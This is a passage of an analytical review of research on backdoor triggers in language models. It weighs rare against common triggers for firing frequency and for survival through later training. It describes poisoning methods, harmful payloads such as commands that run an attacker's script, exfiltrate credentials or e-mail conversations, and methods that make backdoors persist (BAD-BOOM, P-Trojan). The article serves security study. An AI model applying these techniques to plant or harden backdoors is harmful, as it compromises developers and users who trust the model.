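# Rare and common backdoor triggers in language models: how often they fire and whether they survive later training

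## What is the trade-off between a rare trigger and a common one?

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one by poisoning, which means adding their own examples to the model's training data. Without the trigger, a backdoored model answers much like any other, so a developer who does not know the trigger is unlikely to notice the backdoor. Researchers have built backdoors for study in text classifiers, chatbots and, more recently, agents that run commands on a computer.

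Choosing a backdoor trigger seems to involve a trade-off between how often the backdoor fires and whether it survives later training. A backdoor triggered by a string that almost nobody writes should survive, because the later training data hardly ever contain the string, but for the same reason the string will seldom appear in use. A common word or subject will appear often in use, but it will also appear in the later training data alongside ordinary answers, which may undo what the poisoned data taught the model.

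### How a model is trained and where poison enters

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, most of it scraped from the public web. The later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate a much smaller set of good answers to instructions. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model on the pairs themselves, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses them to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the language model's training. Developers of agents often add reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as a bug fix that passes its tests. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, contrasts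 the plentiful, low-quality raw internet text used in pretraining with the small, carefully made datasets used afterwards.

Poison can enter at any of these points. Anyone can write on the web, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker who timed the edits well could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the snapshots that nearly all pretraining corpora include. The attacker may not need many documents. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found in a joint experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

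Post-training datasets are smaller and better guarded than pretraining data, but developers often buy or download them. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, point out that an attacker could publish and promote a poisoned dataset, or take work as an annotator. An attacker can also supply the model itself. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, study the case where a developer runs clean SFT and reinforcement learning on a third party's model that may already contain a backdoor.

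How much clean training a backdoor has to survive depends on when it is inserted. Poisoned web pages land at random positions in the pretraining corpus, so the model processes clean web text before, between and after them, and then goes through all of post-training. A backdoor from a poisoned SFT dataset has to survive the clean examples trained alongside it and the stages after SFT. A backdoor inserted into a finished model only has to survive any further training the buyer does, and the buyer may not do any.

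### Triggers and payloads

The payload is the behaviour that the trigger switches on. In Anthropic's experiment, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets and the payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of an ordinary passage, the trigger and then random tokens, and the models learned from a few hundred of these documents to output gibberish after the trigger. Payloads can do more damage when the model is an agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the model. Zhan and colleagues used a command that uploads a file of credentials.

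Triggers differ in how they get into the input. A rare-string trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, so someone has to insert it. Hu and colleagues used a row of ten half-width full stops from East Asian typography. An attacker would put such a string on a web page or in some other text and wait for an agent to process it.

An ordinary-string trigger appears on its own in the target's normal use. The same team chose file paths containing "anthropic" because it expected such paths to come up when an agent works on Anthropic's machines. An employee who asks the agent to tidy a folder with such a path unknowingly supplies the trigger, so the attacker needs no access to the machine.

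A topic trigger is a subject, person or situation, however it is worded. Yan and colleagues used discussion of Joe Biden. Their poisoned model was meant to answer requests such as "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan" as though the user had also asked it to describe him negatively, and to answer normally on everything else. No single word defines such a trigger; the poisoned examples convey it only by all being about the same subject. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) distinguish triggers based on specific tokens ("syntactic") from those based on meaning ("semantic"), and hypothesise that a trigger that depends on the meaning of a whole prompt is harder to isolate and remove. For comparing how often triggers fire, it is more useful to group ordinary strings and topics together as natural triggers, because both reach the model without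 the attacker's help.

If a trigger topic is broad enough, it no longer separates one input from another. An untriggered poison is the limiting case, because it aims to change the answer to every relevant question. Zhang and colleagues trained models on invented dialogues that always favoured one product over a rival, or always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison such as whether the Yangtze or the Nile is longer. They call this attack belief manipulation, and they contrast its effect on all users with three other attacks that needed a trigger string. The line between an untriggered poison and a backdoor is not sharp. Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that their own attack is strictly "targeted poisoning" and only loosely a backdoor, and one could equally describe a poison that favours HP printers over Epson ones as a backdoor triggered by printer comparisons.

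### Measuring a backdoor

Suppose an assistant receives a million requests in a week and 1,000 of them contain the trigger, so the trigger frequency in deployment is 0.1%. If the payload appears on 900 of those 1,000 requests, the attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. If the payload also appears on 999 of the 999,000 requests without the trigger, the false trigger rate is only 0.1%, but more payloads appear without the trigger than with it. A false trigger rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the trigger frequency.

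The developer then trains the model further on clean data, after which the payload appears on only 450 of the 1,000 triggered requests. The ASR has dropped to 45%, so persistence, the share of the original ASR that remains, is 50%. The activation rate, the share of all requests on which the trigger produces the payload, is trigger frequency times ASR. It falls from 0.09% to 0.045%.

Zhan and colleagues state the two error-like quantities formally. Write x for an ordinary input, x + δ for the same input with the trigger added, π for the model and a* for the payload. Then

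ASR(π) = average over x of 1[π(x + δ) = a*]

FTR(π) = average over x of 1[π(x) = a*]

where FTR is the false trigger rate and the bracketed expression equals 1 if the payload appears and 0 if it does not. The ASR takes the trigger's presence for granted. An attack can have an ASR of 100% and never once fire in the world, because nobody ever enters the trigger.

Researchers measure attack success and persistence differently, which matters when comparing their results. Hu and colleagues draw 32 answers to each prompt and count a success if at least one contains the payload, reasoning that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If each answer had a 5% chance of containing the payload and the draws were independent, this method would give a success rate of 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Zhan and colleagues report the ASR remaining after SFT and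 again after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it still has a measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model, so an attack can qualify even after losing most of its effect.

### The argument in four premises

The preference for rare triggers in text goes back to *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), in which Kurita, Michel and Neubig hid backdoors in a pretrained model using letter pairs such as "cf" and "mn". They warned that a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor on unrelated text, exposing the attack, and that fine-tuning would probably overwrite a backdoor tied to such a word. Many later attacks used rare words for much the same reasons.

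Both halves of the trade-off are already in that warning. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Later training data seldom contain a rare trigger, so nothing in them corrects the behaviour that the poison attached to it.
2. Users seldom type a rare trigger, so the behaviour seldom appears.
3. Users often write a common word or raise a common topic, so a common trigger fires often.
4. Later training data contain the common trigger too, with normal behaviour attached.

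If all four premises hold, an attacker can have a backdoor that lasts or one that fires often, but not both. Premise 4 relies on contradicting examples, which are clean training examples that contain the trigger and show the model behaving normally. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that there are no such examples for a rare trigger.

Kurita and colleagues gave a mechanical reason for premise 1. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal representation of a word according to the examples that contain it, so it barely changes the representation of a word that rarely appears in the fine-tuning data. But the payload also depends on other parts of the model, which clean training changes whatever words it contains, so the premise could fail even for a trigger that never appears in later training.

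Whether an attacker wants a backdoor to fire often depends on whom they want to reach. Kurita and colleagues had in mind someone who wants to get a message past a spam or toxicity filter. That person can type the trigger themselves, and doesn't want the backdoor to fire on other people's text because that exposes it. Yan and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to sway the opinions of ordinary users, who don't know the trigger and have no reason to type it. This attacker needs the backdoor to fire often, so a rare string such as "cf" would be useless unless the attacker could place it in what the model reads.

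Premise 4 is the most demanding. It requires that the later data contain the trigger and show normal behaviour in the circumstances where the payload would otherwise appear. An example that gives Biden's date of birth contains the topic but doesn't show what the model should say about his policies. All four premises also assume that a trigger common in deployment is common in later training data, but the two frequencies can differ. The staff of one company may produce paths with its name in them all day, while the developer's fine-tuning set has few such paths or none. An ordinary-string trigger of this sort would fire often at the company but meet hardly any contradicting examples in later training. A subject of wide public interest is much more likely to be common in both.

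### Three meanings of stealth

Authors often justify a choice of trigger by its stealth, which can mean that the backdoor escapes later correction, gets past filters and tests, or goes unnoticed by users. The choice of trigger affects each differently.

A backdoor is hidden from later correction if clean training leaves its behaviour unchanged, as in premise 1. This depends on whether the training data contains examples that contradict the behaviour, not on whether anyone is looking for the backdoor. A rare trigger string is chosen so that such examples are unlikely.

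A rare trigger is easier for a filter to catch than a common one, but harder for a tester to find by chance. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* that a rare word inserted into a sentence looks abnormal. A simple filter can therefore delete each word in turn and flag those whose removal makes the text much more predictable to a language model. Such a filter would not flag a file path or a politician's name. However, someone who is just trying the model out will almost never type ten half-width full stops but may well ask about a politician.

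Users can also discover a backdoor by setting it off. Yang and colleagues consider a trigger that passes the filter because it is a natural sentence, about having watched a film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. Fragments of that sentence occur in many honest reviews and also set off the backdoor, so reviewers find their texts misclassified and complain. Yang and colleagues measure this with a false triggered rate, the success rate of such fragments. It is narrower than the false trigger rate, which covers all inputs without the trigger. An attacker can tolerate more accidental or frequent firing if the payload is hard to notice. Gibberish at every mention of a well-known politician would draw attention quickly, but a slightly hostile tone might not. When Yan and colleagues inspected their model's answers by hand, they judged the bias hard for people to identify without consulting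 outside sources.

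## How often does a trigger fire, and who supplies it?

Premise 2 is that a backdoor with a rare trigger seldom fires because users seldom type the trigger. Public chat logs give a rough idea of how often they do. WildChat, one of the largest, contains conversations with public ChatGPT services whose users agreed to have their logs released.

### Trigger frequencies in chat logs

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of English conversation rounds in WildChat that contained each of fifteen words, most of them candidate triggers. "Python" appeared in 3.9% of rounds, "inflation" in 0.25%, "penguin" in 0.089% and "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) in 0.0042%, so "Python" appeared over 900 times as often as "petrichor". A round seems to include the model's answer as well as the user's message, so these figures probably overstate how often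 users type the words.

Topics are harder to count than words. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used a language model to label whether each user message was political, and counted a conversation as political if at least one message was. The definition was broad, covering courts, taxes and government services as well as parties. By this definition, 3.3% of conversations in WildChat were political, as were 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat, which comes from a site where visitors compare models. Elections and voting made up only 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, or about 0.16% of all its conversations. The model applied the "political" label somewhat too generously. In a sample that Zu checked by hand, people agreed with 77% of those labels.

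Counts for a person's name are scarcer. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the collection, includes a user's question about Barack Obama and Donald Trump among its examples but gives no count for either name. The table below therefore uses an assumed figure for a name, set slightly below the share of conversations about elections. It also assumes an ASR of 90% throughout, so that only the trigger frequency varies, and treats shares of rounds and shares of conversations as shares of prompts.

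| Trigger | Trigger frequency | Triggered prompts per million | Payloads per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten half-width full stops | about 0 (assumed) | 0 | 0 |
| The word "petrichor" | 0.0042% (measured) | 42 | 38 |
| A politician's name | 0.1% (assumed) | 1,000 | 900 |
| Politics in general | 3.3% (measured) | 33,000 | 29,700 |

A higher ASR can't make up the difference, because ASR can't exceed 100%. A politics backdoor that worked on only 5% of triggered prompts would still produce 1,650 payloads per million prompts, over 40 times as many as the "petrichor" backdoor.

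So premise 2 holds for rates, but whether it holds for absolute numbers depends on the size of the service. Zu cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. A trigger as rare as "petrichor" would appear in about 750,000 of them. A string that nobody writes would still never fire, and most of the support for premise 2 comes from strings of that kind.

The measured frequencies are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that 39% of conversations in a later, larger release of WildChat share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others, and that the ten most common templates alone account for over 15%. One of these templates asks for image prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. A word in such a template looks common even if very few people wrote it. Frequencies also depend on which log is measured. Zu found politics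 in 18.7% of the conversations in ShareChat, which users chose to publish through share links. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) clustered 100,000 English conversations from the LMSYS logs and found that most questions concern coding and software, so a programming term would look more common there than it is among the general public.

### The attacker, the victim or the situation

How often a trigger appears in ordinary users' inputs only matters if those users supply it. The attacker may insert the trigger instead, or it may come from the circumstances in which someone uses the model.

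An attacker who talks to the model directly can type the trigger every time. The number of payloads is then the number of attempts times the ASR, and how often other people write the trigger affects only the risk of accidental firing. Zhang, Guan and colleagues chose "dormant" over the rarer "petrichor" because it is easier to bring into a conversation naturally. An innocent question about volcanoes or bank accounts can lead a model to write it. In their two-turn attack, the user never types the trigger. The model writes it in its first answer, the word stays in the conversation history, and the model then complies with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Once the word had appeared, the four models they tested complied 84% to 100% of the time. The word appeared in 22% to 65% of first answers, because the team chose moderately effective prompts so that it could also test conversations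 without the trigger. With better prompts, it reports that the word appeared nearly 100% of the time.

The attacker can also leave the trigger where an agent will find it. *BadAgent*, an attack summarised in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026), fires when a rare trigger appears either in the user's request or in the environment the agent works in. How often it fires there depends on the chance that the attacker's text reaches the model, which can't be estimated from chat logs. That chance is close to one for an agent that reads every incoming customer e-mail, since anybody can send one, and close to zero for an agent that reads only a company's private files, unless the attacker can write to those files.

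When the victim supplies the trigger, its frequency matters again, but only among the people the attacker is targeting. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a backdoor hidden in the template that formats a conversation for the model. This attack involves no poisoned training, but the problem of choosing a trigger is the same. The paper calls for a phrase that the target population uses unprompted and other people seldom use, such as "please answer precisely" for factual question answering or "include references if relevant" for research assistants.

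In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the attacker builds the trigger from the victims' technical vocabulary by collecting documents and typical queries from their field, finding terms that often occur together, and combining one to five of them. The backdoor fires when a query contains all the chosen terms, in any order. Each added term reduces accidental firing but also makes the trigger rarer, though less so if the terms often occur together. If two terms each appear in 10% of queries, both would appear in 1% of queries if they were unrelated, but in 10% if they always occurred together.

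Suppose a service receives a million requests, 10,000 of them from one company's staff, and the trigger appears only in 500 of the staff's requests. The trigger frequency is 0.05% across the service and 5% within the company. An attacker targeting that company cares about the 5%, while the developer, who looks at all traffic, sees the 0.05%. A file path containing the company's name is an example of such a trigger.

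A trigger that rarely fires can suit the attacker, because a provider is less likely to notice an attack with a narrow target, as Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rapid Poison*. They poisoned a safety classifier, a model that decides whether a request is harmful, so that it would block harmless requests about a chosen subject. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the classifier wrongly flagged 95% of harmless queries naming ChatGPT, but under 12% of those naming Claude or Gemini. The attack was harder to confine to an academic subject than to a name. Across five subjects targeted in turn, the classifier flagged on average 78% of exam questions in the target subject and 4.7% of those in other subjects. If the target subject made up 3.3% of ordinary traffic and the same rates applied, the classifier would flag about 26,000 requests on that subject and 45,000 on everything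 else for every million requests.

The situation can also supply the trigger, without anyone choosing particular words. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the application tells the agent the user's location and network address, and the backdoored agent misbehaves if the location is, say, Reykjavik or the address falls within a certain range. The same work also uses the language of the request and a formal style as triggers. A location or address trigger may fire on almost no requests across all users but on every request from one office. A date trigger goes from never firing to always firing for all users at once. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a case in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger, so the owner's later training activates the backdoor, although the trade-off treats such training as the threat to it.

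### Input length as a trigger

Input length can be a trigger, and every long conversation eventually produces a long input. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models on poisoned examples in which long inputs had malicious answers. A language model can respond to length because it receives the position of each token along with the token itself. To check that position was the cause, the team tested a news classifier poisoned to give one fixed label to inputs of 90 tokens or more on articles of 30 to 60 tokens. With normal position numbers, it gave that label to 24% of the articles, about the share that belonged in that category. When the team doubled the spacing between position numbers without changing the text, the figure rose to 82%, and at triple spacing it reached 100%.

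The models learned the threshold only approximately. One was meant to reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and did not reach 100% until 67 tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute this to models encoding neighbouring positions similarly.

In the experiment most relevant to frequency, a simulated user talks to the model without entering anything the attacker chose. Once the conversation is long enough, the model is supposed to issue a command that e-mails the conversation to the attacker. The model did this correctly in 1% of 100 trials below 500 tokens, 37% of 46 trials between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75% of 32 trials at 700 tokens or more. Seven hundred tokens is about 500 English words, so a trigger like this would be common in any application where people hold conversations of more than a few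 turns.

The 75% comes from 24 successes in 32 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 87%. Wen and colleagues counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the e-mail matched the conversation, so the model may not have copied the whole conversation each time. They did not assume that an application would carry out the command, and they call the experiment a proof of concept whose practical effect depends on the model, the tool interface and the rules for executing commands. The attack would be less effective against an application that asks a person to confirm each e-mail.

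They tested persistence only on the system-prompt backdoor. After they fine-tuned that model on clean news classification, it still leaked its prompt in about 40% of tests with long inputs. This is a single result from one unrelated task, and it doesn't directly measure the persistence of the e-mail backdoor. In another experiment, relevant to premise 4, they added 100 contradicting examples, long inputs with correct labels, to a poisoned training set for news classification. A trigger that covered every length above a threshold kept an ASR of 95%, while a trigger tied to one exact length fell to 78%. Here the trigger that occurs more often held up better. Their explanation is that a wide range of lengths lets the model learn the poisoned signal from many inputs and treat the contradicting ones as exceptions. However, the contradicting examples were in the same training run as the poison,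 so this experiment did not test whether the backdoor survives later training.

### Many chances to fire

A backdoor that fires often gets many attempts. If each triggered input produces the payload with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one payload in n triggered inputs is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a company's coding agent handles 200 tasks a day and 5% of them contain the trigger, which makes ten triggered tasks a day. If clean training has cut the ASR from 90% to 2%, the chance of at least one payload after 35 triggered tasks, in the middle of the fourth day, is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or 51%. After 20 working days it is 98%. The training has postponed the first success by a few days, although persistence is only about 2% and most researchers would report that the backdoor had been removed.

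How much this matters depends on the payload. If it is a command that installs the attacker's software, one success may be enough, as Hu and colleagues assume in their scoring rule. A payload that slants answers about a politician has to reach many people to achieve anything, so the attacker cares about the expected number of payloads, n times p, and cutting the ASR 45-fold reduces the effect by the same factor.

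The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and they may not be. An ASR of 2% could mean that every triggered task has a 2% chance of producing the payload, or that 2% of tasks always produce it and the rest never do. If the company's tasks vary widely, the two cases give the same answer. If its staff ask for the same few things every day, then in the second case probably none of those tasks will produce the payload, and a month of use adds little to the risk of the first day.

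## Why would later training overwrite one backdoor and spare another?

According to premise 1, clean training without the trigger leaves a backdoor intact, and according to premise 4, clean training that pairs the trigger with normal behaviour removes it. Both the mechanics of a training update and the experiments that follow a backdoor through clean training support premise 4 better than premise 1.

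### What one clean update does to a backdoor

In SFT, the developer gives the model an input and a target answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer, so it is close to zero when the model is almost certain to produce it. The gradient measures how the loss would change with each parameter. An update shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, scales the shift.

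The backdoor has a loss too, although the developer never computes it: the negative log probability of the payload on inputs with the trigger. Write L_bd for this loss, G_bd for its gradient and G_cl for the gradient on the developer's clean data. Zhan and colleagues start from the standard approximation for a small step:

L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η (G_bd · G_cl)

The bracket is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their parameter-by-parameter products. If it is positive, the changes that improve the model on clean data also make the payload more likely, so clean training strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor. If the clean data and the backdoor depend on separate parameters, the inner product is zero and the backdoor stays as it was.

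A toy model that can give only two answers, the payload or the normal one, shows where the trigger comes in. Let z be the model's preference for the payload, so that the payload has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the developer trains the toy model to give the normal answer on a clean input u, its preference on a triggered input t changes by about

−η · p(u) · (∇z(t) · ∇z(u))

where ∇z is the gradient of the preference.

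A contradicting example u contains the trigger, and in the simplest case it is the same input as t. The inner product is then a gradient multiplied by itself, which can't be negative, and p(u) is close to 1 because the model still produces the payload. The update therefore weakens the backdoor at nearly full strength. If u has no trigger, the model almost never produces the payload, so p(u) is close to 0 and the toy model learns almost nothing from the example. A real model chooses among a vast number of answers, so training on a clean example always adjusts something. The adjustment affects triggered inputs through the parameters that both kinds of input use, and it can strengthen or weaken the backdoor.

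How much a triggered input has in common with the inputs used in later training depends on the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Cao and colleagues on backdoors that undo a chatbot's safety training. When the trigger was short, the model's internal activity on a triggered request still mostly reflected the harmful request itself. One round of renewed safety training on harmful requests therefore left the backdoor nearly useless. When the trigger consisted of complete sentences, it dominated the internal activity, and the attack success rate stayed high after several rounds.

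Sharing parameters with normal abilities can also protect a backdoor. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch the language of the answer. The trigger activated attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language. Clean training that keeps a model fluent in a language may keep such heads working, and so preserve the backdoor.

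### Coding agents through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues made the most direct measurements, tracking a backdoor in agents that fix software bugs. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a code comment containing TEST MODE between vertical bars, which could appear in the task description or in something the agent read while working. They planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair showed the same situation, but one included the comment and the malicious command, while the other had no comment and showed the normal next step. All three models then produced the command on each of 100 triggered test cases.

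Zhan and colleagues then simulated later training by a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor. They ran 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 transcripts of successful bug fixes, then 150 reinforcement learning updates on 1,600 tasks, with a reward that depended on fixing the bug. The bugs in the developer's SFT data did not appear in the data used to plant or test the backdoor. They repeated the procedure with a version of each backdoor that the attacker had strengthened before release.

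| Model | ASR after planting | ASR after SFT | ASR after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after SFT | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure is a count out of 100 test cases, so differences of one or two points between the last two stages are not meaningful. A separate test, which put the comment at the earliest possible place in the interaction, found some larger rises during reinforcement learning, such as from 6% to 12% in the 30B model. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether these rises would recur.

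The backdoor may have survived reinforcement learning because there was so little of it. The learning rate was 100 times smaller than in SFT, and training ran for 150 updates instead of 3,000, so it probably changed the model much less. Commercial developers may use a different balance of SFT and reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues mention Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, which went through continued pretraining, a short SFT stage and large-scale reinforcement learning. Their results don't show how that much reinforcement learning would affect a backdoor.

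Whether the clean data contained the trigger matters more for the trade-off. Zhan and colleagues added the comment only to the examples for planting and testing the backdoor, and the developer's data were ordinary bug-fixing transcripts. Zhan and colleagues don't report how often the comment occurred naturally in those transcripts, but a comment of that exact form is unlikely to appear there by chance. If it never did, the developer's data contained no contradicting examples, and SFT still removed 80% to 93% of the ASR. That goes against premise 1, at least for SFT on the task the attacker targeted.

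The choice of task may explain much of the loss of backdoor behavior. A triggered test case is a bug-fixing transcript with one extra comment, and the clean data consist of thousands of bug-fixing transcripts with a normal next step. Because these inputs are so similar, the model probably uses most of the same relevant parameters for both. SFT on poetry or customer service might have removed less of the backdoor behavior.

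Another 3,100 updates on the same transcripts lowered the 7B model's attack success rate only from 20% to 17%. When Zhan and colleagues switched to 4,871 unseen transcripts of failed attempts, the rate fell to 2% over a further 3,100 updates. One explanation is that gradients are small on data the model has already learned, so further updates on that data barely change its parameters. But the new transcripts also differed in quality, and Zhan and colleagues do not claim that novelty caused the drop.

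The particular sample of data also made a difference. An earlier version of the experiment used the same trigger, payload and training settings, but had some overlap between the attacker's and the developer's data. The ASR after SFT was 40% for the 7B model and 49% for the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. Only two complete transcripts appeared in both the planting data and the developer's SFT data, so the reason for such a large difference isn't obvious.

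Planting the backdoor lowered the 30B model's benchmark performance, which limits how well the result applies to a real attack. The clean model solved 101 of 300 tasks, and the backdoored one solved 20. A developer who checked the model against its published scores would have noticed the drop.

### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues explain why some backdoors survive by two properties of the backdoored model before later training. One is backdoor strength, the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss (plus a tiny constant), which rises as the payload becomes more likely. In the toy model, it is almost equal to the preference z. Backdoors with an ASR of 100% can differ greatly in strength. A preference of 5 corresponds to a payload probability of 99.3% and a preference of 10 to 99.995%, a difference that a test of 100 prompts could hardly detect. If each contradicting example lowered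 the preference by 0.1, the payload would become less likely than the normal answer after 50 examples for the weaker backdoor and after 100 for the stronger one.

Gradient compatibility is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient:

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

where ‖G_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient. It was negative for the original backdoor in all three models (−0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 at 3B, 7B and 30B), so the formula correctly predicted that clean training would weaken them.

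To test the effects of strength and compatibility, the team made many variants of one backdoored model and put each through the same clean SFT. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept more of their ASR. Strength and compatibility depend on the same parameters, so the team could separate them only approximately.

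The strengthened backdoors in the table had higher strength than the originals and slightly positive compatibility. Two versions of the strengthening procedure with parts removed produced backdoors that fired on most inputs without the trigger, with false trigger rates of 99% and 87%. Both lost their entire ASR within the first pass through the clean data. The toy model predicts this loss because, if the payload also appears on ordinary inputs, p(u) is large there and every clean example acts as a contradicting example. These backdoors also had negative compatibility, and Zhan and colleagues note that the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the false triggers. The toy model also suggests that an untriggered poison should be easy to correct wherever the later data cover its subject.

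### Narrow basins

The first-order formula is least useful for a freshly planted backdoor. When the model is almost certain to produce the payload, the backdoor loss is near its minimum of zero and its gradient is tiny, so the inner product is tiny too, whatever the clean data contain. Compatibility doesn't reflect how small the gradient is, because it divides by the gradient's length. The effect of later training then depends on how steeply the backdoor loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum.

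In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) shifted the weights of backdoored models by controlled amounts and recorded the backdoor loss. Ordinary poisoning left the models in a sharp, narrow basin, meaning that the loss was low only within a small region of parameter values. Clean SFT moved the parameters modestly, but far enough to leave that region and break the backdoor. On this account, almost any sufficiently large change to the parameters would break the backdoor, even if the clean data did not specifically train against it.

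*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* tests the explanation with an attack called BAD-BOOM, which plants the backdoor in a wider basin. The triggers were the proverb "no cross, no crown", the word DEPLOYMENT and discussion of Joe Biden. The models had between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and later SFT covered sentiment classification, school mathematics or general instructions, without the triggers. The paper reports that BAD-BOOM backdoors consistently kept a high ASR, while many conventional ones did not. This supports the explanation, although the method may have made the backdoors more robust in other ways. The Biden result is not evidence against premise 4, because no later example contradicted the backdoor.

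A similar picture may explain why a model's ordinary abilities survive fine-tuning. Chen et al. (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that benign fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities as long as the parameters stay inside the basin. They also found that the loss always rises sharply in the worst directions, and that adversarial fine-tuning moves the model in nearly those directions. By analogy, an example that contradicts a backdoor pushes the model in nearly the worst direction for that backdoor, while a clean example on an unrelated subject pushes it in a roughly arbitrary one. Even a wide basin might then give little protection against contradicting examples.

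### Triggers that agree with clean training

If direction matters as well as distance, an attacker could look for a trigger whose gradients align with those of ordinary tasks. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, using a method called P-Trojan. They compared its triggers with a string of rare tokens and a string optimised only to produce the payload, a refusal to answer. None of these triggers appeared in the later training data.

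In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the P-Trojan trigger and the string optimised for the payload both had an attack success rate of 100% at release. After supervised fine-tuning on clean examples of the sentiment task that the attacker had poisoned, the P-Trojan trigger stayed at 100% and the other string fell to 4%. Both triggers were equally rare in the later data, so rarity can't explain the difference. The rare-token string's success rate also fell in three small models, from 100% to 70%, 46% to 0%, and 87% to 4%. After further training on code and mathematics, it was at 10% or below in all three, while P-Trojan was at 99% or 100%.

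That further training included clean examples of the sentiment task, which a developer might add to keep the model from forgetting it. When Cui and colleagues left these examples out, P-Trojan's ASR in the 1.5B model fell to 67%. The clean examples therefore helped preserve the backdoor, as expected if their gradients were aligned with the backdoor's.

The measured agreement fits the first-order formula less well. In the smallest model, the cosine similarity between clean and poisoned gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the rare-token string. Both are positive, so a simple reading of the formula predicts that neither backdoor would weaken, yet the rare-token string's ASR fell by 30 points. Cui and colleagues took these gradients with respect to the model's final-layer representation of the tokens, and gradients can agree there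 without agreeing across all the parameters that training changes. The rare-token backdoor may also have weakened because training moved the model out of a narrow basin.

Their own theory allows for both effects. If clean training doesn't make the model worse at the clean task, they derive the bound

L_bd(after) ≤ L_bd(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos φ

where Δ is the most that the training moves the parameters, β limits how sharply the loss can curve, G limits the size of the gradients, cos φ is their cosine similarity and υ is a positive constant. The second term grows with the distance moved and is larger in a sharp basin, while the last term rewards agreement. Cui and colleagues conclude that with perfectly aligned gradients the backdoor loss can't rise, but by their own bound this holds only while Δ is below 2υG/β. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that match images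 with text: if the gradients agree and the learning rate is small enough, a clean update doesn't reduce the ASR.

P-Trojan had a smaller advantage when Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7B coding agent, using the earlier version of their data. Its attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning was 52%, against 40% for the unoptimised comment.

The developer's training method matters as well. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, compare full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which freezes them and trains a small correction. Full fine-tuning generally removes more of a backdoor. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that the correction overcomes the backdoor once its scaling factor exceeds

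s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

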